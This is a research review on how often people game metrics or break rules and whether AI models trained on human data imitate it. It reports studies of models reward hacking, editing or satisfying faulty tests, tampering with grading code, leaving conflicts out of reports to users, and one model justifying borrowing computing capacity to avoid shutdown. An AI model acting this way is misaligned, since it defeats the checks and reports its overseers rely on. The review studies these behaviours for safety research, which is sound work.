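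The report on this recall describes engineers writing the conditions and choosing the speed, not a machine picking up bad habits from people. The engineers may have had human drivers in mind, though their version was more cautious than many of the drivers in Berkeley, who rolled through at up to 10 mph or faster. They could reverse their decision by changing the software. A habit that a system has learned from millions of recordings is harder to remove, because no single instruction produces it.

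A second recall, in February 2023, covered all 362,758 vehicles with the software. The regulator's examples included driving straight from a turn-only lane and not coming to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023).

### Learning from drivers chosen for driving well

By then Tesla was changing its method. Greenspun (2023) quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk on a new planner, the part of the software that decides where the car should go. The planner used a neural network that learned from examples of what people had done, instead of relying only on rules that engineers had written. The network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million video clips, and it worked very well after about 1.5 million.

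The company copied only some of its customers' driving. Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, told Isaacson that "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Staff, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

That standard should remove tailgating, swerving and near misses, but it is probably less effective at removing rolling stops. Passengers give five stars for a smooth, safe and reasonably quick ride, and a ride can be all three when the car rolls gently past an empty junction. Unless the graders were also told to check the car's speed at the stop line, many clips rated as good driving would have contained rolling stops. A filter removes only the faults it checks for, which is also why text filters keep fluent fake reviews.

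Musk demonstrated the new version, V12, in a live video from Palo Alto in August 2023. He said the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that at one junction the car slowed down but crossed the painted line without stopping. Eighteen months earlier, Tesla had disabled the rolling stop that its engineers had programmed. The most likely explanation is that the new system had learned the habit from people, although one lapse in an unfinished product could have other causes.

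Musk and Ashok Elluswamy, who ran the software team, then discussed how rarely drivers come to a complete stop. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk put the share at barely 5% and that his companion corrected it to 0.5%. Kothari's article attributes the lower figure to Elluswamy, who said it came from data Tesla had analysed.

The 0.5% is lower than any rate outside observers have reported, including Trinkaus's 1%. Cars that measure their own speed will detect a crawl that an observer would count as a stop, which could explain part of the difference. The figure may also be a rate per driver rather than per stop. In Notebookcheck's version, 0.5% of drivers stop completely at all stop signs. A driver who stops fully 77% of the time, with each stop independent of the last, would have about a 0.5% chance (0.77^20) of stopping fully at 20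 signs in a row. In Kothari's version, only 0.5% of people actually stop, which sounds more like a rate per stop. The two readings imply very different driving, and the number is weak evidence for either without knowing the sample, the speed threshold and the amount of cross-traffic.

Musk also said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. If 0.5% really was the rate per stop, this would have taken a heavy hand. Take a system that reproduces the proportions in its training data. To make it stop fully on 99% of approaches, a developer would have to give each recorded full stop a weight w relative to each roll, where

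0.005w ÷ (0.005w + 0.995) = 0.99

which makes w about 20,000. At a full-stop rate of 15%, the weight would be about 560. Throwing away nearly all the clips of rolling stops would have the same effect, but could leave few examples of some kinds of junction. Neither report of the drive explains which method Tesla used.

Some researchers have argued for copying rolling stops, or at least for taking account of them. In *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tavassoli, Cymbalist and colleagues (2019) recorded people driving set routes in Los Angeles and found that many made rolling stops, known locally as "California rolls". They suggest that such data could help self-driving cars behave more like people and so avoid being hit from behind. A car that stops fully where local drivers usually roll may surprise the driver behind it. The data could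 instead be used only to predict what other drivers will do, which would not require the car to break the law. According to Teslarati, Isaacson reported that American regulators were studying whether to let self-driving cars creep through stop signs as people do.

In *Article 39*, a set of evidence prepared for European approval, Tesla still describes training on selected human driving. It says that the network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans" and that its handling of traffic rules emerges from this learning. Tesla also asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to keep up with surrounding traffic, which amounts to asking regulators to accept a common human violation because it is common.

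As support, Tesla examined 708 random samples of European driving in which the system had exceeded the speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car went no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. Because every sample involved speeding, the result doesn't measure how often the car speeds. A system that closely imitated human drivers would also rarely exceed the median speed on a road where everyone speeds.

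Tesla reports that cars using the software had 40–69% fewer major collisions than Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. If that is right, a system can copy some illegal habits and still be safer than the people it learned them from. But Tesla is seeking approval, and its comparison does not control for weather, traffic or time of day. Drivers also choose when to turn the system on, and they supervise it while it runs.

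### Engine users in chess databases

Online chess is a much clearer case of metric gaming. Each player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. Chess programs, known as engines, play far better than any person, so a player who secretly copies an engine's moves gains rating points without becoming more skilled. The game record then lists the engine's moves under the player's username.

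Researchers use these records to build programs that play like people rather than like engines. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young, Siddhartha Sen, Jon Kleinberg and Ashton Anderson presented Maia, which predicts the move that a player of a given strength will make. They trained nine versions, for ratings from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games from Lichess, a free site that publishes its players' games. They left out very fast games and moves made with little time on the clock, which removes hurried moves but doesn't address cheating.

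Developers can filter out some of the cheaters. Lichess publicly marks accounts it has caught breaking its terms, and its game files label games that ended in a rules infraction. But a player caught in June may have been using an engine since March, so developers have to check accounts as well as games, and check them again later. They will still miss players whom Lichess never caught.

Chess.com, the largest chess site, estimated in 2020 that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheat. If those players played as often as everyone else and used an engine in every game, they would account for at most 0.14% of the moves. The site has a commercial interest in a low figure, and players who consult an engine only once or twice a game are hard to detect, so the true share could be several times higher, though it would still be small.

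Cheats do not stay evenly spread across ratings, though, because copying an engine wins games and raises a player's rating. If all the cheats, 0.14% of players, ended up in the top 5% of ratings, they would make up nearly 3% of the players there. This would hardly affect a program that imitates beginners, but one that imitates strong amateurs would learn from many more engine moves. The resulting error would also be hard to spot, because strong players and engines often choose the same move.

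### Annotators who hand in a machine's work

A recording of a driver rolling through a stop sign accurately shows what the driver did. Developers also pay annotators to produce training data, for example by writing sample answers, summarising texts or choosing the better of two replies. If an annotator pastes in a chatbot's answer, the demonstration is false, because it is presented as a person's writing.

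In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West tested how common it was for online workers to use language models for their tasks. They hired 44 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier to tell people's summaries from ChatGPT's and recorded keystrokes, which show whether a worker typed or pasted the text. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. With so few workers, chance alone could move the estimate by about 15 percentage points either way. The rate for other work could also be much lower, because summarising is a task that chatbots do well and people find tedious.

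A larger follow-up, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, found that the rate of language model use was about 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use the models, and making it harder by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. Use without instructions is hard to call cheating, since nobody had told these workers that a chatbot was off limits, although a buyer of the summaries would probably have assumed that a person wrote them. Using a model after being asked not to is much closer to falsification.

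In a 2025 study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, about a third of participants on Prolific, another site for paid online studies, admitted they had used language models to answer open-ended survey questions. The share of answers that came from a language model is probably lower, because the third includes anyone who had ever done it.

There is less evidence from inside the annotation industry. The business magazine *Inc.* reported in June 2025, based on internal documents, that the data company Scale AI had struggled with "spammy behavior" by unqualified contributors on work for Google's Gemini models. The report gives no rate for this behavior. Scale said that the report was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

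Companies try to catch careless annotators by scoring them, and annotators can game the scores. One common score is how often a worker agrees with others who judged the same pair of replies. If the majority prefers the longer reply in 65% of pairs, a worker who reads nothing and always picks the longer reply will score 65%. Honest workers do not score much higher, because people's judgements differ. The people OpenAI hired to compare replies for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A company that dismissed everyone below 70% would catch the worker who never reads, but also some honest people with unusual judgement. It would also teach the rest to guess what the majority will pick.

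## Whether models trained on human data reproduce the conduct

Pretraining moves a language model towards the rates of metric gaming and rule-breaking in its training text, but few people use a model straight after pretraining. Developers first train it further on sample conversations, and often on tasks where a program scores its work. Either step could weaken or strengthen a habit learned from human text. Some researchers have therefore changed the training text and measured whether the model's conduct changed. Others have given people and models the same task.

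### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. All four had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most documents about AI removed. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced an important decision. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

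They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The second choice is misaligned, meaning it serves the AI's own goals against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The researchers had generated the added documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. They generated none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect carried over to them.

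| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would make the misaligned choice about half the time, because the researchers showed each pair of actions in both orders. A score of 51% is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing. The documents about bad behaviour had no effect on the held-out scenarios, while the documents about good behaviour had a very large effect on both sets of scenarios. Many of the latter describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so a model may learn more from them than from texts that never mention that action.

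The model trained on hardly any text about AI still made the misaligned choice in 22–31% of scenarios. Its answers may reflect stories about people who protected their jobs or seized power, or the model may have been too small to follow the scenarios and simply guessed. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

All four models then went through the same further training on sample conversations and preferred answers. Unexpectedly, the model with the added bad behaviour then made fewer misaligned choices than the model with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. When they added such documents only towards the end of pretraining, they found lasting increases in misaligned choices. The benefit of the good documents lasted better. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on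 them made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, against 34% for the model with ordinary text.

The researchers trained each model only once, and picking one of two written options is much easier than carrying out a task. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites a later study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of similar documents often did not last through further training or carry over to more realistic tests.

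All the added and removed text was about AI systems, so the results do not show whether text about people who cheat would have a similar effect.

### Describing reward hacking without showing it

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested conduct closer to metric gaming. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, generated one set of documents about a fictional world in which Anthropic's language model, Claude, often games its reward, and another set in which it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking at length but contain no examples of an AI doing it. The researchers continued the training of several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that they could game.

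One task was to write a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. The response counted as reward hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. Another task asked for a list of likely political donors, scored only on the number of donors and how much they could give. In the largest model of an internal series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set of documents, or fell to 3.5% after the second. In Claude Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%.

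These rates depend on loose definitions. In some tasks, pretentious language counted as a hack, and Hu and colleagues point out that a harmless answer could fit such a definition. One of the other models also showed no increase after the first set. Clear misconduct was far rarer. When Haiku could tamper with the code that graded its work, it tried to in 0.02% of cases without the documents and 0.09% after the first set.

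Further training that was more realistic removed the increases in tampering and nearly all of the increase in deception. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some of these could be due to chance. The researchers present the work as preliminary and consider the amount of text a major limitation. The first set contained 150 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times. A real corpus rarely contains that much concentrated text about one habit of a profession.

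The experiment shows that a description alone can change a model's conduct. But the descriptions were of Claude, and the models tested were candidates to become Claude. A court report about a dishonest banker, by contrast, does not describe how its reader will behave.

### Training on examples

In 2025 Taylor and colleagues tested demonstrations instead, with a training set called School of Reward Hacks. It has 1,073 tasks of 35 types, according to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study that used the tasks as a test. Only 100 of the tasks involve programming. Each prompt asks for a piece of writing or code and says how it will be graded, using a measure that is easy to exploit. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), each task comes with one sample answer that games the measure and one that does the job honestly.

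Taylor and colleagues trained models on the gaming answers. According to Thaman's (2026) summary in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the models went on to game new kinds of task and sometimes behaved harmfully in ways unrelated to scores. The gaming in the training data was low-stakes, so the models were not copying harmful examples.

The experiment on demonstrations used far less text than the one on descriptions. Even if each sample answer were 1,000 tokens long, the set would total about a million tokens, less than 1% of the 150 million that described Claude as a reward hacker. This suggests that demonstrations have more effect per word, but the experiments used different tests, so the size of the difference is unknown.

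The format of the training data may matter as much as whether the data demonstrates gaming or only describes it. School of Reward Hacks presents a request followed by an assistant's answer, the same format a chatbot later encounters with users. A fake restaurant review also demonstrates gaming, but it appears on a web page with no visible request or stated measure. It is much less certain that a model trained on such reviews would learn to game a measure when a user asks for help.

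The human data most like School of Reward Hacks is probably the sample answers that developers pay annotators to write. If a company scores annotators on length and they pad their answers, the developer will train the model on padded answers in the same format the model will use for its own. A modest number of such answers could affect the model more than a much larger number of web pages about cheating.

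None of these experiments varied how much human cheating the training text contained, so none tests the main question directly. Such a test looks affordable. A full training run took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, but they got most of the benefit by adding 500 million tokens of documents to a model that had already finished pretraining. After the same further training, that model made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for one that had seen such documents throughout.

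A researcher could do the same with text about people. One model would train on accounts that condemn cheating, another on accounts that approve of it, and a third on records containing false entries that nobody has exposed. All three would then do tasks where a false report earns a higher score. The third model would be the most informative, because no filter can find undetected falsification in the data.

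### People and models with the same instructions

The die-roll task gives a direct comparison between people and models. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 390 Americans wrote instructions telling somebody else how to report a series of die rolls for them. The writers earned one cent for each point reported. Another 975 people carried out the instructions and earned a bonus for following them. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also received the instructions.

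When asked for honest reports, people and models nearly always gave them. Llama obeyed 79% of the requests to report the highest number every time, and the other three models obeyed 98%. But about half of the people refused and reported the true rolls, although it cost them money.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully. The models obeyed about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task.

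A model that faithfully imitated these people would have refused far more often than these models did. Their obedience therefore most likely comes from the later training that teaches them to follow instructions, rather than from human text. If so, they would have been more honest in this task if they had behaved more like people.

The comparison measures obedience rather than a tendency to cheat unprompted. The models earned nothing from a false report, so those with honest instructions had no reason to lie. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and models released since then may refuse more often. Ending the instructions with a sentence that flatly forbade misreporting made most of the models' reports honest. A general reminder about fairness worked well on GPT-4, but the three newer models still mostly obeyed instructions to misreport.

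Köbis and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, that bear on where dishonest training data comes from. Some participants reported their own die rolls, while others used one of three methods to delegate the reporting to a simple computer program.

| How participants made their reports | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported ten rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what the program should report after each roll | about 75% |
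| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The 95% is much higher than the honest share in the Zurich experiment. In this study, the die appeared on the participants' own screens, so they may have realised that researchers could check, and they could earn at most 60 cents. The more important result is that the honest share fell when people could get a false report without writing it themselves. About half of those who chose training data picked a set in which some or all of the reports were too high.

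A program that copied such a data set would cheat far more often than the people who chose it do in person. How often the program cheats therefore depends both on the conduct of the people in the data and on whoever selects the examples, who may have a stake in the result. The participants chose among three ready-made sets for a few cents, and a company's staff might be more careful, or under more pressure.

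### Dilemmas answered as an AI and as a person

A model could know a lot about human cheating and still not cheat when it acts as an assistant. Ozer and Nti (2026) give some evidence for this in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They put 1,400 workplace dilemmas to seven current models, each dilemma offering an honest course and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped so that the results looked clean. The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases when they answered as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when instructed to assume human impulses, "including stress, frustration and a drive for self-preservation".

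Almost all the shortcuts came from two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, both made by Chinese companies. When playing a human, DeepSeek chose the shortcut in 25% of dilemmas with no pressure and in 65% when the scenario included a threat to shut it down. Four of the seven models never chose a shortcut in either role.

The answers that took a shortcut contained an average of 3.2 of the justifications that criminologists have catalogued among human offenders, such as denying responsibility or claiming that nobody would be hurt, while honest answers contained almost none. In DeepSeek's answer, the justification for borrowing another team's computing capacity was that a one-day delay was minor compared with the model's own survival.

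The models' excuses are better evidence than their shortcuts that they learned from people. Any system under pressure to finish a task might find a shortcut, but an excuse doesn't help finish it, and these excuses closely resemble human ones. They suggest that the models have learned what people who cheat tend to say, and that further training keeps most of it out of their answers as assistants. But an instruction that mentions stress and self-preservation also hints at the expected answer, so the 9% doesn't estimate how often people would take these shortcuts, or how often the models predict people would.

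### What models say and what they do

Ozer and Nti then had the same seven models do 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions said to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. A model counted as cheating if it edited the test file or wrote its program to satisfy the faulty test.

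| Models | Shortcuts chosen in the dilemmas | Cheating on the programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 240 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 200 | 103 of 120 (86%) |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 200 | 83 of 120 (69%) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 of 200 | 120 of 120 (100%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus | 63 of 400 | 161 of 240 (67%) |

The models that chose shortcuts in the dilemmas were not the ones that cheated most on the programming tasks. Across the five models in the original plan, the correlation between the two was weak (0.30) and could easily be chance. It was close to zero once the researchers added Gemini and Kimi. With so few models, neither figure is precise. The programming tasks also differed from the dilemmas in subject and format, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that a model misreported its own tendencies. But it is a good reason not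 to infer a model's conduct from its answers to hypothetical questions, including those that Tice and colleagues used.

It is debatable whether all of this counts as cheating. The instructions conflicted, and a programmer might reasonably have concluded that the employer really wanted the tests to pass. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, no model cheated in any of 280 attempts. If the models had learned a strong habit of cheating from human text, it should have been harder to remove.

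The models' reports are harder to excuse. In 97% of the cheating cases, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification, but the models explained this clearly to the user in only 30% of the reports. Kimi explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cases, and Gemini in none of its 120.

As with people, the prospect of a check sometimes reduced cheating. A note that a human auditor would review every change cut cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75%, and by Kimi from 57 of 60 attempts to 26. The note had no clear effect on the other models that cheated. In the analysis Ozer and Nti had registered in advance, its overall effect was too small to rule out chance.

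These rates come from tasks that could not be passed without cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three commercial programming assistants mostly on problems that could be solved without cheating. On 145 such problems, OpenAI's assistant wrote known answers into its program instead of solving the problem 0.7% of the time, Anthropic's did so 2.1% of the time, and Google's never did. On nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or were wrong, the assistants did this on four, three and two.

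Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast resembles the one among New York teachers and the students in the word game, who cheated far more often when a result fell just short of its target. This resemblance doesn't prove imitation. Cheating helps a person or a machine most when honest work falls short, so a system that had never encountered human cheating could show the same pattern.

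Ozer and Nti tested only models, so their results cannot show whether a model cheats more or less than the people whose code it learned from. A proper comparison would require giving professional programmers the same flawed tasks and a similar incentive to pass every test.

### Reinforcement learning as the rival explanation

Gaming in AI systems can come from reinforcement learning as well as imitation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training raises the probability of whatever led to a high score. If a shortcut scores better than honest work, training will make it more common, even if no person demonstrated it.

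Such a process can produce gaming without examples of human cheating to copy. Gabor and colleagues describe an early case involving GenProg, a program that repaired software by trying random changes and keeping the ones that scored well. GenProg had no training text from which to learn dishonesty. It had to fix a program that sorted lists, and the test checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg's solution returned an empty list, which always counts as being in order.

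That case shows that imitation isn't necessary for gaming, but not how much it contributes to gaming by today's language models, which learn through both imitation and reinforcement. Thaman compared two models from the company DeepSeek with the same design and pretraining. V3 then learned mostly from sample answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Both did the same multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs. Each task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or using files meant for the grader.

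V3 used a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and R1-Zero did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was about 23 times as high overall and was higher in all four groups of tasks. Both models had the same pretraining, so human web text cannot explain the difference.

The rates for V3 in the separate groups look more exact than the sample allows. Thaman describes ten instances of a six-step task in each group, so a single exploit in 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7%, but the reported rates run from 0.4% to 0.8%. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the overall gap.

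More seriously, the two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining. V3 learned from selected sample answers, and R1-Zero did not. If pretraining on human text leaves a model with a 5% rate of using shortcuts, the sample answers might have lowered V3's rate to 0.6% while reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's to 13.9%. But if the rate after pretraining was already close to 14%, reinforcement learning would have added almost nothing, and V3's sample answers would account for nearly the whole gap. The comparison is consistent with both possibilities because it does not include the rate straight after pretraining.

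Measuring that rate would be hard, since a model that has only been pretrained tends to continue a text rather than work through a task. A researcher could address this by giving both versions the same brief training in the task's format. Hu and colleagues did something similar in one part of their experiment by rewarding models only for formatting their answers correctly.

Because the two DeepSeek models share the same training text, comparing them can show that later training matters, but not whether the amount of human cheating in the text also matters. R1-Zero also solved slightly more of the tasks than V3 (81.2% against 77.8%), and a model that is better at reasoning may simply notice more shortcuts.

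Other companies' models show a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o used shortcuts in 0.9% of cases, while o3, which relies much more on reinforcement learning, did so in 11.8%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 0.8% and 4.6%. These models differ in many more ways than the DeepSeek pair, so the results are consistent with reinforcement learning causing gaming but don't prove it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Thaman says were also trained with reinforcement learning, used no shortcuts on the standard tasks. On harder versions of the tasks, their rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, and R1-Zero's rose to 22.3%.

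The spread among current models supports the same conclusion. In the programming tasks with a faulty test, cheating rates ranged from 0% for two models to 100% for another. All of these models presumably learned from large, overlapping parts of the web. Their developers filter the text differently, but probably none removed nearly all examples of human cheating while another kept them. Differences in later training are a much more likely cause, so the amount of cheating in human text doesn't predict well how often a finished model will cheat.

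Human text could still supply the shortcuts that reinforcement learning then makes common. Training can reward only what a model tries, and a model that has learned about a trick from text may try it sooner. Jose and Stastny tested a similar idea by training a version of Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 synthetic documents, which presented reward hacking as acceptable on the grounds that it helps developers find weak points. They then trained this model and an ordinary copy with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests.

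The model with the approving documents learned to cheat faster and more reliably, and it was cheating in nearly every run after 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps. In unrelated tests after learning to cheat, such as one that gave it a chance to frame a colleague, it behaved worse than models that had learned to cheat without the documents.

In the runs that learned to cheat, however, both versions cheated nearly all the time by the end. The text changed how soon and how reliably cheating appeared, but not how common it eventually became in those runs. If human accounts of cheating work the same way, they will matter most when developers use little reinforcement learning or stop it early. The prompts in this experiment also told both versions about the available tricks. Without those hints, the ordinary copy would have had to find the tricks by itself, and the documents might have given the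 other copy a larger advantage.

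## The rates compared, and what selecting for high scores does to them

Measured rates of gaming and rule-breaking run from under 0.14% of online chess players to 85% of drivers at a stop sign on a clear road. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted. The last column shows whether each rate is probably too high or too low for the group studied.

| Conduct | Method | Counted over | Rate | Likely error |
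|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players secretly using an engine | The site's own estimate | Players, ever | Under 0.14% | Too low |
| Scientists fabricating, falsifying or altering data | Surveys | Scientists, ever | 2% | Too low |
| Duplicated images that look deliberate | Inspection by eye | Biology papers | 2% | Too low |
| Possibly unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo | Review of account patterns | Accounts | 2% | Either way |
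| Adults cheating on tests in Chicago | Search of answer patterns | Classrooms, per year | 4–5% | Too low |
| Securities fraud | Comparison with Arthur Andersen's former clients | Large listed companies, per year | 10% | Probably too low |
| New York teachers lifting exams over a pass mark | Bunching | All core exams | 5.7% | Small |
| The same | Bunching | Exams that would have just failed | 44% | Small |
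| Danes leaving out income | Random audits | All income | 2% | Too low |
| The same | Random audits | Income that only they report | 40% | Too low |
| Psychologists claiming to have predicted a surprise | Survey | Their published findings | 10% | Probably too low |
| The same | Survey | Psychologists, ever | 47% | Probably too low |
| Students with a goal and cash overstating their word count | Experiment | All reports | 10% | Slightly too high |
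| The same | Experiment | Reports when one word short | 48% | Slightly too high |
| Lying about a die roll | Experiments | People who rolled the worst number | About 50% | Too high for life outside the laboratory |
| Cheating in Atlanta schools | Investigation | Schools tested | 49% | Far too high for other districts |
| Not stopping fully in Qatar | Roadside count | Drivers, any traffic | 75% | Small |
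| Not stopping fully in Berkeley | Roadside count | Drivers with a clear road | 85% | Small, but only three signs |

### Where the methods agree and where they clash

Most of the rates for serious falsification fall between 2% and 10% when counted over whole groups, whether or not their members were tempted. These rates come from quite different methods, including statistical searches, checks of published images, and surveys. It would be surprising if the true rate in similar institutions were as low as one in a thousand. But researchers study places where they expect to find gaming, so the range may not hold for work in which nobody has much to gain.

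Some of the agreement between the rates is also accidental. Two per cent of scientists admit to fabricating, falsifying or altering data, and 2% of biology papers contain images that somebody seems to have duplicated on purpose. Suppose that each scientist works on 50 papers in a career and that each paper has five authors. If 2% of scientists had falsified one paper each, only 0.2% of papers would be affected. To reach 2%, each offender would need to have falsified ten papers. So either offenders do it repeatedly, or many more scientists have done it than admit it, or biology is worse than other fields.

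The clearest disagreement is between official case counts and the other estimates. Confirmed fraud among scientists is at least ten times rarer than admitted fraud, even on cautious assumptions, and Chicago dismissed about one teacher for every 30 classrooms that probably cheated. The case counts are less reliable here because they include only cases that someone reported and someone else proved.

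Laboratory experiments also appear to clash with surveys, since half the people counted in the experiments lie, while only a few per cent of survey respondents admit to falsification. Most of that gap may come from who is counted. The experiments count people who have just rolled a losing number and can gain by lying, whereas the surveys include scientists whose results came out as they hoped. Some real disagreement remains, because Germans who tossed a coin at home and told a telephone interviewer the result reported almost honestly, although they too could gain by lying and nobody could check.

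Four studies in the table each give two rates for the same conduct by the same people. The higher rate is roughly five to twenty times the lower one, only because the two rates use different denominators. These differences are as large as most of the differences between methods.

### The rate when gaming would help

For a system that imitates people, the rate that matters is conditional. It is the share of occasions on which people game when they can, when it pays, and when honest work is about to fall short. If people never game otherwise, then

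overall rate = share of occasions that tempt people × rate on those occasions

In New York, teachers raised the scores of 5.7% of all exams and 44% of near misses, so about 13% of exams were near misses (0.057 ÷ 0.44). Suppose a school trains a system on those teachers' grading. If the school uses it for every exam, the system will raise about 5.7% of the scores. If the school sends the same system only the disputed papers, all of them a few points short, it will raise 44%.

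Developers are likely to want an AI system's help when a task is hard or a deadline is close, which is also when people are most tempted to cut corners. The rate of corner-cutting that researchers measured on ordinary days could therefore be several times too low for the days when developers use the system.

The conditional rate varies more than the table's figures of 40%, 44% and 48% suggest. One of those figures is a share of income and the other two are shares of decisions, so their similarity may mean little. In Chicago, teachers of weak classes had good reason to cheat once the district raised the stakes, yet the rate of cheating on any one section of the test rose by well under one percentage point. Those teachers would have had to tamper with answer sheets, while a New York teacher only had to find one more point in an essay.

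An imitator can also match the conditional rate only if its data show what tempted people. An exam paper shows a score of 64, but the data usually don't show that a principal threatened to dismiss a teacher. A system trained without that information would imitate the teacher's cheating at the same rate on all papers that look alike, whether or not there had been a threat.

### Taylor's bound

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit group working on AI safety, proposed the quantilizer in a paper written in 2015. A quantilizer keeps the best-scoring actions until their base probabilities add up to q, and then picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often people take it. Because the probabilities of the kept actions add up to q, dividing each by q makes them add up to 1. Hence, for every action,

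probability under the quantilizer ≤ base probability ÷ q

At q = 0.1, a quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was among people. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of following the base distribution, and at q = 0.01 at most 100 times, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's results. No other strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better on the proxy score.

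Applied to the measured rates, the bound gives these ceilings:

| Conduct | Base rate | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players using an engine | 0.14% | 0.28% | 1.4% | 14% |
| Duplicated images that look deliberate | 2% | 4% | 20% | No limit |
| Cheating in Chicago classrooms | 4.5% | 9% | 45% | No limit |
| Lifted scores, all New York exams | 5.7% | 11% | 57% | No limit |
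| Lifted scores, near misses only | 44% | 88% | No limit | No limit |
| Not stopping fully in Qatar | 75% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Once the base rate of a behavior reaches q, the bound allows the quantilizer to do it every time. For the drivers in Qatar, the bound rules nothing out at any useful value of q, because failing to stop was the norm. The choice of denominator matters here too. In New York, the overall rate of 5.7% suggests a ceiling of 57% when q is 0.1, but a quantilizer draws on what people do in the situation it faces, and in near misses the base rate is high enough that the bound sets no ceiling.

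The ceilings are reached only if the conduct always ranks in the top fraction. Metric gaming often will, because it aims to raise a score. For example, teachers passed the pupil on fewer than half of near-miss exams. If the possible gradings of such an exam are ranked by whether the pupil passes, a 0.5-quantilizer passes the pupil 88% of the time and a 0.1-quantilizer always does.

Selection can also move a system from a mild breach to a serious one, depending largely on whether the score takes the breach into account. Only 4% of the Berkeley drivers did not slow down at all. If the proxy score is speed through the junction, the fastest tenth is made up of those drivers and another 6% who barely slowed. A 0.1-quantilizer would therefore drive through without slowing 40% of the time, ten times as often as the people it copied. If the score instead rewards full stops, which 14% of the drivers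 made, the top tenth contains only full stops, so the quantilizer would always stop.

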